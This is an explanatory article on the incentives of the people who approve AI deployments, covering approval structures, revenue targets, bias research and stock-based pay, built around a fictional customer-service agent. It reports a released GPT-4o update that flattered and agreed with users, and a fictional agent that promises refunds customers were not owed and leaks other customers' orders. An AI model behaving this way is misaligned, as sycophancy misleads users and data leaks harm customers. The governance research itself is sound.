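# Incentives for the people who approve AI deployments inside organisations

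## What a deployment decision is and who makes it

A deployment decision is an organisation's choice to release an artificial-intelligence (AI) system it has built or bought to users, put it to work internally, widen its use, or withdraw it. An approver is a person or body that must agree before a deployment goes ahead, such as a product executive, a risk committee or a hospital's review board. Most approvers are paid by an organisation that gains when they say yes. This gives them a conflict of interest, meaning a private stake that could sway a judgement they owe to others, whether or not it does. Researchers have long studied how pay, legal duties, reporting lines and stopping powers affect that stake in banking, aviation, auditing and workplace safety. The subject is new in AI, and much of the best evidence still comes from those older fields.

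The law mostly leaves the choice with the company. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* reproduces the European Union's voluntary code for developers of general-purpose models. Signatories with the riskiest models commit to basing decisions about whether to proceed with development, market release or use on whether the risks are acceptable. The signatories also write the criteria for "acceptable", so much depends on who inside the firm applies them.

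### From proposal to release

Fernhill, a fictional software company, sells help-desk software to shops, banks and hospitals. It has built a customer-service agent that reads and answers customers' messages and can issue refunds of up to £200 without a person's approval. Six people have a part in releasing the agent.

| Person | Part in the decision | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Product manager | Proposes the launch | A bonus of 20% of salary if the agent goes live by 30 September |
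| Evaluation lead | Runs the tests and prepares the evidence | Finishing tests by the scheduled date |
| Risk reviewer | Recommends yes, no, or yes with conditions | No sales target, but the chief product officer writes the reviewer's annual rating |
| Chief product officer | Decides | £12 million of new yearly sales from the agent |
| Chief executive | Hears appeals | Company revenue growth of 30% |
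| Head of operations | Can switch the agent off after launch | 60% of conversations closed without a human |

In 2,000 simulated conversations, the agent promises 30 refunds that customers were not entitled to and reveals another customer's order four times. At 10,000 conversations a day, that would mean about 20 such leaks daily. The evaluation lead wants three more weeks to find the cause, which would push the launch past 30 September. The risk reviewer recommends launching on time with refunds capped at £20 and no access to order histories. The chief product officer accepts the cap but keeps the access, because the sales demonstration depends on it. The reviewer can appeal to the chief executive, but would have to argue from a probability against the chief product officer's sales forecast. After launch, the head of operations could still pull the agent, but that would mean missing the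 60% target.

Nobody at Fernhill is dishonest, and each step looks defensible. But all the targets in the table favour deployment, and the one person without a target relies on the person with the largest target for a good rating.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a real chain of this kind, for an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. Staff put each new version through automated tests, hands-on sessions with experts (informally "vibe checks"), safety tests, and a trial with a small share of users. The automated tests and the user trial looked good, but some of the experts felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. No test measured sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with the user, and OpenAI launched the update based on the users' reactions. It completed the rollout on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it was clear that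 something had gone wrong, and on Monday the company began a full rollback, which took about a day.

The experts who had noticed something could only advise. Failed safety tests could block a launch, but the tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI has since committed to treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the user trial looks good. OpenAI's account of the episode does not cover anyone's pay or targets, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the mistake came from incentives or from an honest misjudgement about which evidence to trust.

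### Advice, approval and veto

The easiest way to tell these powers apart is to look at what happens when the person objects to a launch. If the objection is recorded and the launch goes ahead, the person has the power to advise. If the launch stops until a superior overrules the objection, the person has the power of approval. A veto is the power to stop a deployment that others want, and its strength depends on how firmly the rules prevent them from overturning it. Fernhill's risk reviewer can only advise and appeal, although the job title suggests more power.

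Company documents are often vague about who makes the deployment decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and to record why it judges the risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that judgement would no longer hold. A Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. Under the policy Anthropic had in mid-2025, the chief executive took part in the go/no-go decision, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). It remains unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives, according to the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

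*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) suggests separating the people who gather the evidence from the people who decide. A team of company staff would run the tests, put the technical restrictions in place and write a report. A separate board would then decide whether the company may use the system internally, who gets access and for what purpose. The paper prefers outside experts to employees for the board because they have less of a conflict of interest, but it concedes that an external board may fail if others can disband or overrule it.

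A small firm can't easily afford two bodies. *A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2025), written for developers of medical AI, recommends a single documented meeting in which everyone reviews the report and tries to agree on whether the work is good enough. The meeting includes the leader responsible for balancing the algorithm's risks against business needs. This arrangement is cheap and leaves a record, but the evaluation staff have to speak in front of the person with the most at stake in the launch.

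### Release, internal use and adoption

Fernhill's agent could reach the world by three routes, with a different approver and different people at risk on each.

If Fernhill releases it to the public, Fernhill's executives approve it and the public bears most of the risk, but outsiders can at least see the results. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists user reports, analysis by researchers, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors as signals that a public release produces. Companies often respond once a problem becomes visible.

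Internal deployment means making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Fernhill's engineers might let the agent's underlying model edit the company's own code months before any customer uses it. Kwon and Casper point out that developers often run such systems with fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and may let them change code, launch training runs or call on other AI systems. The approver may be an engineering manager whose own team saves time by using the system. The people at risk, who cannot see the decision, include customers whose data the system reads and, where the system helps build later AI, the users of those later products. There may be no obvious moment to make the decision, because staff adjust an internal system continuously and there is no launch date to prompt a review. The Future of Life Institute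 recommends that developers assess these risks before broad internal use. OpenAI applies its framework to models it has released, but only "in some cases" to internal ones.

Then there is adoption, where a bank or a hospital buys the agent. Here a second approver enters, perhaps an operations director with a cost-cutting target or a hospital committee set up to review AI. This approver knows the setting well and the model hardly at all. Fernhill is in the opposite position, and each can suppose that the other has done the checking. Speakers at a 2024 workshop, reported in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), gave several examples of where the harm lands:

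- Cristina Banks described a call centre that automated its easy calls to save effort. The staff, left with nothing but hard ones, became more stressed and anxious.
- David Bates noted that hospitals can inform patients that AI plays a part in their care, but that patients cannot currently opt out.
- Aiha Nguyen cited New York City's chatbot for businesses, which gave wrong information about the law. The employees and renters whose rights were at stake would have had to discover the violation themselves and file a complaint.

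These are panellists' illustrations, not measured effects, but in each one the people who bear the risk take no part in the approval. At the same workshop, Missy Cummings warned against assuming that a system built for one setting will work in another, so a seller's tests can't establish whether a system will work in the buyer's setting.

### Two ways to be wrong

An approver can mistakenly approve a harmful deployment or block a useful one. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) showed mathematically that the way approvals are arranged changes the balance between these errors, even when everyone is honest.

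Let *p* be the chance that one reviewer passes a given system. If two reviewers must agree, the chance of approval falls to *p*². If either can approve alone, it rises to *p*(2 − *p*). Suppose Fernhill considers 100 systems, of which 80 are useful and 20 harmful, and each reviewer passes 90% of the useful ones and 20% of the harmful ones. The average results are as follows.

| Who must say yes | Useful systems approved (of 80) | Harmful systems approved (of 20) |
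|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 72 | 4 |
| Both of two reviewers | 64.8 | 0.8 |
| Either of two reviewers | 79.2 | 7.2 |
| Any two of three reviewers | 77.8 | 2.1 |

Requiring a second signature stops 3.2 more harmful systems than a single reviewer does, but it also blocks 7.2 more useful ones. It is worthwhile only if a harmful launch loses more than 2.25 times what a useful one gains (7.2 divided by 3.2). That is probably true for an agent that sorts emergency patients, but may well be false for one that answers questions about parcel deliveries. The majority vote stops more harmful systems than the single reviewer and blocks fewer useful ones, but it requires three reviews for every system. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) lists staff hours and delay among the familiar drawbacks of committees.

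Adding approvers is a poor substitute for fixing their incentives, which Sah and Stiglitz deliberately left out of their analysis. The figures also apply only if the reviewers judge independently. If the second merely follows the first, the second signature adds nothing. If a launch bonus makes both reviewers lenient, so that each passes half of the harmful systems, requiring both signatures still lets through five of the 20, more than one unbiased reviewer would.

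Approvers' incentives depend partly on which errors people will notice. When Fernhill's launch slips by three weeks, the missed date and lost sales appear in that month's figures and can be traced to a named person. If the delay prevents a leak, nobody can identify the customers who were spared. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, found the same pattern in more than a dozen case studies of companies trying to improve their processes. Skipping maintenance or documentation raised output immediately, while the damage came later and was hard to trace to its cause. Managers therefore learned that pressure worked, and firms promoted people who rescued troubled projects over those who had kept theirs out of trouble.

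Evidence from American politics is mixed on whether people reward prevention. An often-cited study found that voters rewarded governments for disaster relief but not for preparedness, yet later research, described in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), found that people favour candidates who put prevention first. These findings may mean that prevention earns credit when someone points it out to the people who give credit, which few launch reviews do.

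Some approvers lean towards refusal. The US Food and Drug Administration does not earn a drug's profits, and it takes the blame if an approved drug kills. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that it therefore puts too much weight on harm from drugs it approves and too little on harm from drugs it holds back. They express this as a weight, *w*, on each death a drug causes relative to each life it saves. Someone with *w* = 1.5 would only just accept a drug with a 15% chance of saving the patient and a 10% chance of killing them, since 1.5 × 10 = 15. They would set *w* at 1. A launch bonus with no penalty for later harm pushes a company's approver below 1, and a rule that punished approvers for every incident could push them well above it. An incentive scheme that only makes refusal safe for the approver is not enough, because refusing a useful medical system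 also leaves people worse off, though they will rarely know it.

### Three levers

An organisation can change an approver's behaviour through what the approver gains or loses, what the approver knows, and what the approver can enforce.

An approver's gains and losses include bonuses, promotion, legal liability and the goodwill of colleagues. They matter most when one part of a job is easy to measure and another is not, a situation economists have modelled formally. Deadlines are also incentives. A 1992 law set time goals for drug reviews and brought in fees from drug companies. Viscusi and Zeckhauser report that the median approval time for standard drugs then fell from 22 months in 1993 to about 12 in 2003. They credit the drug regulator's own decisions as well as the law, and note that others worried haste might compromise safety.

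The people who propose a launch usually control the evidence for it, which gives them an advantage even over someone who can veto it. In one company that Repenning and Sterman studied, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because each of them overstated progress and hid known defects, hoping that somebody else's would surface first. Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Error with Endogenous Agendas* models a regulator that can veto a product but knows less about it than the firm does. In the model, which bad products are approved depends partly on how much it costs the firm to run tests before submitting. When testing is short, bad approvals are more likely for large firms, which can test cheaply, and wrongful rejections fall mainly on small ones.

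Enforcement covers the power to delay a launch, attach conditions to it, stop it, or withdraw the system afterwards. Criteria fixed in advance help because an approver can hold to them when the launch date is close. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template from an organisation that evaluates AI models, has developers compare test results with risk tiers set beforehand and then check whether the safeguards match the measured risk. But the levers affect one another. If Fernhill gives its risk reviewer a veto but lets the chief product officer decide the reviewer's annual rating, the reviewer will have good reason to use the veto rarely.

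## How revenue targets bias judgement

Fernhill's chief product officer has a sales target for the customer-service agent and must also judge whether it is fit to release. That is a conflict of interest even if the officer judges perfectly. It is easily confused with other causes of bad approvals. The officer would be corrupt if they believed the agent was unfit and approved it anyway for the money. Someone with nothing to gain who misreads a test log makes an honest error. A risk reviewer who thinks the launch should wait, but signs because their boss writes their annual rating, is giving in to pressure from a superior.

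Bad approvals have different causes, which need different remedies. Punishment can deter a corrupt approver, who knows what they are doing. Better tests reduce honest errors. A reviewer under pressure needs protection, since their judgement is sound. A conflict of interest is harder to treat, because the approver may sincerely believe the answer that pays. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this "moral seduction" and argue that professionals are often unaware of how far their conflicts have compromised them. The cause of a single bad approval is rarely clear, but a long run of decisions might reveal it, because honest errors should include both wrong approvals and wrong refusals, while errors caused by a launch bonus should mostly be wrong approvals.

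A revenue target can distort an approval by drawing the approver's time and attention away from safety, which the approver may notice. It can also change what the approver believes about the system.

### Effort moves to what pays

When American reformers proposed paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores, critics objected that teachers would neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, turned that objection into a general model of pay. Suppose a Fernhill executive has two tasks: raising revenue, which the company can measure, and making the agent safe, which it cannot. The model needs these symbols:

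- *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the executive's efforts on revenue and on safety. Both count from what the executive would do on a flat salary, so a negative *t*₂ means skimping on checks that would otherwise have happened.
- *B*₁ and *B*₂ are what one more unit of each effort is worth to the company.
- γ (gamma) is how strongly the tasks compete for the executive's energy. At 0 they don't compete at all, and near 1 an hour on one is almost an hour lost to the other.
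- α (alpha) is the bonus rate, the share of each extra pound of measured revenue that goes to the executive.
- σ² is the variance of measured revenue that comes from luck, and *r* is how much the executive dislikes uncertain pay.

The personal cost of the work, in money terms, is ½*t*₁² + ½*t*₂² + γ*t*₁*t*₂. The squared terms make each extra hour harder than the one before. The last term makes safety work harder for someone who has already spent hours on revenue.

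The executive gains α from each unit of revenue effort and nothing from safety effort, and so works on each task until the extra cost equals the extra reward:

*t*₁ + γ*t*₂ = α  and  *t*₂ + γ*t*₁ = 0

Solving the two equations gives *t*₁ = α/(1 − γ²) and *t*₂ = −γα/(1 − γ²). If the tasks compete at all, any positive bonus reduces safety work, even though nobody at Fernhill has asked for less of it.

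The company then chooses α. It wants the largest total gain for itself and the executive together, because it can divide that total however it likes through the fixed salary. The total is the value of the work, less the cost of the effort, less the cost of making someone's pay depend on luck:

*B*₁*t*₁ + *B*₂*t*₂ − (½*t*₁² + ½*t*₂² + γ*t*₁*t*₂) − ½*r*σ²α²

Substituting the executive's efforts leaves an expression in α alone:

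(*B*₁ − γ*B*₂)α/(1 − γ²) − ½α²/(1 − γ²) − ½*r*σ²α²

It is greatest when

α = (*B*₁ − γ*B*₂) / (1 + *r*σ²(1 − γ²))

The numerator is the value of a unit of revenue effort minus the value of the safety effort it displaces. The denominator reduces the bonus when luck matters a lot or the executive strongly dislikes risk. The results below use *B*₁ = 1 and *r*σ² = 1.

| Situation | Best bonus rate | Change in revenue effort | Change in safety effort |
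|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue is the only task | 0.50 | +0.50 | none |
| Safety is worth as much as revenue (*B*₂ = 1, γ = 0.6) | 0.24 | +0.38 | −0.23 |
| Safety is worth twice as much (*B*₂ = 2, γ = 0.6) | −0.12 | −0.19 | +0.11 |
| Safety work makes selling easier (*B*₂ = 1, γ = −0.6) | 0.98 | +1.52 | +0.91 |

Taking safety into account cuts the best bonus from 50p to 24p per extra pound of revenue. If Fernhill ignores safety and pays 50p, the total gain is slightly below zero, so the company would do better to pay no bonus.

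With γ = 0.6, the best rate turns negative once safety is worth more than about 1.67 times as much as revenue (1 divided by 0.6). A negative rate would pay the executive for losing sales, which anyone can do without effort, so a flat salary is the practical choice. Holmstrom and Milgrom also arrive at a flat salary for any job in which the unmeasured part is essential, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. They use this result to explain why home-renovation contracts seldom reward finishing on time, because a builder rushing to meet the date would stop taking care.

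These assumptions suit a salesperson better than an approver. In the model, pay rises in a straight line with results, which works best where results build up steadily over time. Fernhill's product manager gets the whole bonus for launching by 30 September and nothing for launching a day later, and the harm from a bad launch may be one rare event long after the bonus is paid. Effort is also only part of an approver's job. Refusing a launch takes no more work than approving it, but it gives up all the revenue. The assumption that nobody can measure safety is too strong, since Fernhill's tests did count leaks, though paying people on such counts tempts them to game the counts. *B*₂ is also only the value of safety to the company. If most of the harm falls on outsiders, the bonus rate that is best for the company is still too high for everyone else.

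The direction of the effect probably survives all this, but the exact figures do not. No company knows its own γ.

Evidence from banking suggests that revenue targets bias judgement towards approval. *Loan prospecting and the loss of soft information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2018) studied a controlled experiment in which a bank paid some loan officers by the volume of loans they made. Those officers made 31% more loans, and the loans were 15% larger. On paper the borrowers looked no worse than before, but the default rate rose by 24%. The officers had begun to rely more on hard information, which can be recorded on a form, and the bank's default model lost its predictive power.

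A similar thing could happen in a launch review. Test scores are the hard information, and an experienced tester's unease, like that of OpenAI's experts before the GPT-4o update, is the soft information. The problem is harder with AI because a bank eventually finds out which loans went bad, whereas a company may never hear about much of the harm its system does.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest dividing the work so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another does the rest. Fernhill has only half done this, because the chief product officer still rates the risk reviewer. Competition may also push companies to favour sales over careful judgement. Heider and Inderst (2012) modelled loan officers who must both find borrowers and pass on what they learn about them. As competition grows, finding borrowers matters more, and banks lower their standards.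 They may even ignore soft information entirely and turn the officers into salespeople on steep commission.

### Judgement shifts as well

In the multitask model, the executive knows exactly how much safety work has gone undone, but real approvers may not. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether people with a conflict of interest can still judge accurately when they want to.

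In one experiment, 139 professional auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms each read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half read that they were working for an outside investor. The company's auditors approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. Their own valuations also favoured the company, but the difference was not statistically significant.

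The gap of eight percentage points is modest, but a few words on a page were enough to produce it. The auditors had no real client and no fee at stake. They were also unusually wary, since the consent form had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. The researchers also varied whether the auditors worked out their own answer before or after judging the company's. The order made no significant difference, so the experiment doesn't support one simple safeguard for launch reviews, which is to have reviewers commit to an answer before they see the proposal.

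The next experiment tested whether money causes the bias. In it, 112 paid volunteers worked in groups of four: a buyer, a seller, and an agent for each, who advised them on the price of a company called E-Settle. Everyone read the same file. After giving their advice, the agents wrote down a private valuation that only the experimenter would see. They earned an extra $3 if this valuation was within $3 million of $14 million, the value that a panel of eight accounting and finance professors had settled on.

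At that point the agents had good reason to ignore which side they represented, but they couldn't. The sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. They knew their role had affected them, but the sellers' agents thought it had raised their figure by only about $0.9 million, and the buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million.

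Some agents received a fixed $9, some a share of their client's result, and some a small fee plus whatever future business the client chose to give them. These differences in pay had no significant effect on the private valuations. In a third experiment every agent received a fixed $9, and the gap between the two sides remained, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Spending a few minutes getting to know their clients, rather than never meeting them, made no significant difference. In that experiment 57% of agents bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were.

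Agents seem to have been swayed by whose side they were on, not by pay. This suggests that removing bonuses might not fix approvals, but the finding about pay is weaker than the rest. Each of these two experiments had only 56 agents, split among three conditions, and the sums were a few dollars, so they could easily have missed a real effect. Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2013), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, did find an effect of pay among bank loan officers with many years of experience. Officers working under permissive incentives rated loans as significantly less risky than officers who judged the same loans under pay for performance.

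A company has reason to take the launch bonus away from anyone who judges safety, but that is unlikely to be enough if the person still sits with the product team and thinks of the launch as "ours".

### How the ethical question disappears

*Ethical Fading* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 2004) describes a form of self-deception in which people serve their own interests while believing that they have kept to their principles. They stop noticing the ethical side of a decision, and it looks to them like an ordinary question about schedules or budgets. People at Fernhill's launch meeting spend an hour discussing whether the sales demonstration would work without order histories, when they should be asking whether it is acceptable to show customers each other's orders.

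Tenbrunsel and Messick identify four things that help this along. Each is easy to imagine at Fernhill:

- Euphemisms: the team calls a leaked order an "edge case".
- A slippery slope: the last version leaked twice in 2,000 conversations and nobody minded, so four times doesn't seem like much of a change.
- Mistakes about causes: the team blames the leaks on the supplier of the underlying model, or on customers who phrase their questions oddly.
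- A view of the situation centred on oneself: the chief product officer can picture the ruined demonstration in detail, and the affected customers hardly at all.

Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman write in *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations* (2019) that people predict their behaviour by thinking about what they should do, act on what they want at the moment, and later remember having acted more ethically than they did. In June, Fernhill's reviewer would probably have said that any leak of customer data should stop a launch. By late September, the question is how to get the launch through. This is another reason to write release criteria before there is a launch date to protect.

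Deadlines may make ethical fading worse. Rees and colleagues cite an experiment in which negotiators who stood to lose something were more likely to lie than those who stood to gain, but only under time pressure. When a launch is behind schedule, the person approving it faces both a potential loss and a deadline.

Traders who recommended a fund connected with Bernard Madoff's fraud knew that its steady returns were statistically impossible. One recalled that everybody was curious but would stop wondering and conclude, "There couldn't be anything bad."

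It is hard to establish how much of this is fading, because self-deception and simple greed look the same to an outsider. In another experiment that Rees and colleagues discuss, negotiators who could win $100 misrepresented their information more often than those who could win $1. Greed is enough to explain this. The paper proposes that a large reward also makes people focus more narrowly on themselves, and cites research showing that incentives make people's sense of themselves as moral less accessible to them. This evidence for fading is suggestive, but less direct than the evidence that roles bias valuations.

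Codreanu (2026) considers fading especially dangerous where accountability is diffuse, pressure is constant and the hierarchy discourages dissent. Fernhill's launch involved six people, one of whom rated another, so it fits that description fairly well.

### Whether disclosure or training helps

In research summarised by Decision Science News, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore found that disclosing a conflict of interest, the usual remedy, can backfire. Advisers may feel morally licensed to give more biased advice because they have given fair warning, and listeners struggle to correct for the bias. Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest* connects this with anchoring, the tendency of a first figure or opinion to pull later judgements towards it even when people know it is unreliable.

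Suppose Fernhill's product manager opens the launch meeting by mentioning the bonus and then calls the leaks trivial. The others in the meeting know to discount that opinion but can't tell by how much. Declaring a conflict of interest is more useful if it leads to someone else making the decision.

Tenbrunsel and Messick expect little from ethics training that ignores self-deception. A course can teach people how to answer an ethical question, but that doesn't help someone who no longer notices that there is one to answer. This is an argument, not a trial result, and Rees and colleagues are more hopeful that knowing which situations are risky helps people catch themselves. The E-Settle experiment gives some reason to doubt their view, because the agents knew they were biased and had a financial incentive to be accurate, yet corrected for far too little of the bias.

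Fines can also encourage the behaviour they are meant to prevent. *Stumbling into bad behavior*, an article by Bazerman and Tenbrunsel, describes an experiment in which people who faced a modest fine for breaking an agreement broke it more often than people who faced none. The fine led them to treat the decision as financial rather than ethical. A large penalty might work differently, but a small bonus deduction for each safety incident could have the same effect on a product team.

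Moore and colleagues conclude that removing partisan allegiances may be the only way to remove the conflict of interest. Their three experiments can't prove this, but they suggest that an organisation should put more effort into choosing who judges than into urging people with a conflict to be objective.

### What staff at AI companies report

None of the experiments so far involved anyone approving an AI system. There is plenty of evidence from AI companies, but nearly all of it is testimony. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies of "responsible AI", the industry's term for work on matters such as fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. More than 120 of the studies reported that companies often gave this work lower priority than other AI development.

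The details resemble what the multitask model predicts. Evaluation staff often had to work within timelines and budgets that product or model teams had set, which left time only for superficial checks. When managers assigned engineers, they prioritised building models over testing them. Leaders resisted evaluation work when it would cost money or delay a launch, and some evaluation staff's colleagues chose better-resourced work instead. Start-ups found evaluation harder still because they had to worry about survival.

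The review also reports improvement. Recent studies describe dedicated roles, established testing procedures and far greater awareness than in 2019. Some companies now count good documentation of model evaluations towards employees' performance targets. This makes one part of safety work measurable, which gives ambitious employees a reason to do it, although practitioners worry that documentation will become box-ticking.

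These studies cannot isolate the effect of a revenue target. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, with some overlap, and only two ran controlled experiments. The figure of 120 is the number of studies that mention the problem, not the number of companies that have it. People who do responsible-AI work may also overestimate how much of it their employer needs, as specialists in any field might. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they see the industry up close but also have a stake in it.

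Smaller studies have similar findings but add little evidence. Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine practitioners for *Beyond the Algorithm*, and they described pressure to put speed and efficiency ahead of ethical reflection. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using governance documents, public statements and reports. It concludes that competition can cause ethical oversight to lose its influence even while the formal structures remain in place. Such sources can show that a review body exists and that people argued over it, but they seldom show why a particular person approved a deployment.

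The combined testimony makes it likely that commercial targets crowd out safety work at many AI companies. It is unknown how often they change the final decision on a launch, or by how much.

### The argument that safety pays

Some people doubt that revenue and safety conflict much. A company that releases a harmful system may lose customers, damage its reputation and attract regulators, so a sensible revenue target should already include safety. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners often make this case to their superiors, and that it can work. Teams put more effort into explaining how their systems reach decisions once customers visibly asked for explanations. Regulation, including laws not yet in force, also gave staff a reason that the whole company recognised, particularly where a legal or compliance department already existed.

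Reputation and regulation raise *B*₂, the value of safety to the company. In the model, this gives the company a reason to cut the revenue bonus, but the approver's behaviour doesn't change until the company does so. A chief product officer with a target for this year gains little from a reputation that will benefit the company in five years. Customer demand affects the approver more directly. If the hospitals that buy from Fernhill refuse to sign without a good test report, testing helps to close sales, and the two tasks no longer compete. A high revenue bonus then increases safety work too, as in the last row of the table.

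Many practitioners in the review said that arguments based on profit were more likely to produce surface-level compliance than real change. Several studies describe companies that adopted fairness tools mainly for publicity, which is a form of ethics washing, or followed ethical practices only where these suited the business.

The business case is also weakest where an independent-minded approver would matter most. Fernhill's customers can punish a leak only if someone traces it to the agent, and people who never bought anything from Fernhill have no business to take elsewhere. When a developer uses a system only internally, there may be no customer to ask for the test report.

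## Paying the people who approve

Even if a company takes away its approvers' launch bonuses, their stock can reward them for approving a deployment. AI companies give their staff much of their pay in stock, and an approver with a large holding gains whenever investors value the company more highly.

### The case for cash

In 2024, critics of this practice proposed that AI companies pay their risk evaluators, the staff who judge how dangerous a system is, in cash. The argument goes like this:

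1. The staff who judge whether a new model is safe to build and release receive a large part of their pay in stock.
2. That stock would probably lose value if the company stopped building or releasing new models.
3. An evaluator whose warning stops a release therefore loses money, possibly a huge sum.
4. Someone in that position may warn too late or not at all, perhaps without noticing why.
5. Cash keeps its value whatever the company decides, so cash pay would remove the conflict of interest.

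The claim about how companies pay looks right. Job advertisements at the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI indicated that safety staff also received stock. By one informal estimate, mid-level engineers and researchers at large AI developers earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in stock.

The claim about the share price is weaker. Investors would surely value a developer less if it stopped releasing models, but they may not react to a three-week delay, and they might even welcome one that spared the company a scandal.

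Paying evaluators in cash wouldn't remove the whole conflict either. They would still want their employer to stay in business and give raises, and they may own stock from earlier years. If evaluators only advise, the executive who decides on deployment may hold far more stock than any of them.

### What stock does to a decision

Suppose an approver at a large developer has $2.4 million of unvested stock, meaning stock that the company has promised but will hand over only if the approver stays for some years. Blocking a release would cut the share price by 5%, which would cost the approver $120,000. Approving it would add two percentage points to the chance of a disaster that halves the price. The expected loss from approving is the added chance multiplied by the loss:

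0.02 × 0.5 × $2,400,000 = $24,000

On money alone, the approver should say yes. The answer changes only when the added chance of disaster, *p*, is high enough for the two losses to match:

*p* × 0.5 × $2,400,000 = 0.05 × $2,400,000, so *p* = 10%

The size of the holding cancels out of this equation, so an approver with a tenth as much stock has the same break-even risk of 10%. The figure depends only on how far the price falls in each case.

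The size matters once the approver cares about anything besides money. Imagine that, quite apart from the stock, this person would give up $1 million to prevent the disaster and $20,000 to see a useful system released. With no stock, they would block any release that added more than 2% to the risk (20,000 divided by 1,000,000). With a holding worth *H*, they block only when

*p* × ($1,000,000 + 0.5*H*) is more than $20,000 + 0.05*H*

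The same reasoning applies to the other kinds of pay in the table. With the deferred bonus, the company holds back $300,000 for some years and cancels it if the disaster happens, which is a simple form of clawback.

| Pay at stake | Cost of blocking | Expected cost of approving a 2% risk | Break-even risk, money only | Break-even risk, money and conscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.4 million of stock | $120,000 | $24,000 | 10% | 6.4% |
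| $240,000 of stock | $12,000 | $2,400 | 10% | 2.9% |
| None (fixed cash salary) | $0 | $0 | none | 2% |
| Cash salary and deferred bonus | $0 | $6,000 | 0% | 1.5% |
| Cash salary and deferred bonus, earned only if the system launches | $300,000 | $6,000 | 100% | 24.6% |
| $2.4 million of stock and deferred bonus | $120,000 | $30,000 | 8% | 5.6% |

The proposal uses fixed cash to leave the decision to the approver's own judgement. The deferred bonus slightly favours refusal, because the approver loses nothing by blocking a useful release. If the company pays the same bonus only for a launch, the clawback does little to correct the incentive to approve, and the approver would accept almost a one-in-four chance of disaster.

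Putting a bonus at risk also does little to offset a large stockholding. The company would have to put $4.8 million of bonus at risk, instead of $300,000, to bring the stockholder in the last row back to a break-even risk of 2%. This assumes the harm always comes to light before the company pays the bonus. If that happens only one time in three, the expected cost of approving the 2% risk falls from $6,000 to $2,000 for someone with the bonus and no stock.

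Stock exposes approvers to the company's losses, so it makes them careful, but only about harm that investors price in. If a release is certain to hurt people but would take only 4% off the share price, an approver paid in stock still does better financially by releasing it, because blocking costs 5%. The price also cannot fall by more than 100%, so on money alone the approver breaks even at a 5% risk of bankrupting the company, even if the same event would also kill thousands of strangers. Harm from a system that a company uses only internally may never affect investors.

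### Objections to cash

Some people who favour cash overall concede that stock makes a warning more credible, because an evaluator who would lose $120,000 by stopping a release presumably means it. In the example, colleagues can infer from the large stockholder's warning that the risk is above 6.4%, but from a warning by the evaluator on a fixed salary they can infer only that it is above 2%. However, the stockholder stays silent about risks between 2% and 6.4%, which is tolerable if the company would ignore such risks anyway but dangerous if it would have acted on them.

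In a well-run company, what a warning costs the evaluator who gives it shouldn't matter much. The evaluator would estimate the risk, and the company would do what it had already agreed to do at that level of risk. Defenders of paying evaluators in stock answer that no AI company works this well and that such rules are hard to write. They have a point, but a company can make warnings credible more cheaply, for instance by having a second team repeat the tests.

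Another objection is that stock makes evaluators ordinary colleagues. Engineers may accept a painful decision from someone who shares the loss, and resent it from someone who seems to belong to a rival camp of safety people. This is plausible, but in the E-Settle experiment, merely acting for one side biased people's private valuations even when their pay was fixed. The loyalty that makes colleagues listen to an evaluator could also change what the evaluator tells them. A sense of shared ownership might help if warnings usually fail because executives ignore them, but it makes things worse if they usually fail because evaluators talk themselves out of seeing the danger.

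Replacing $600,000 of stock per person each year with cash would cost $12 million for 20 risk evaluators, compared with $600 million for 1,000 technical staff. The net cost would be smaller because the company could sell the stock it no longer gives away. The administrative difficulties are more serious. The company has to define who counts as a risk evaluator, which it should be able to do anyway, and people may hesitate to take the job if it means giving up stock whose price is rising fast.

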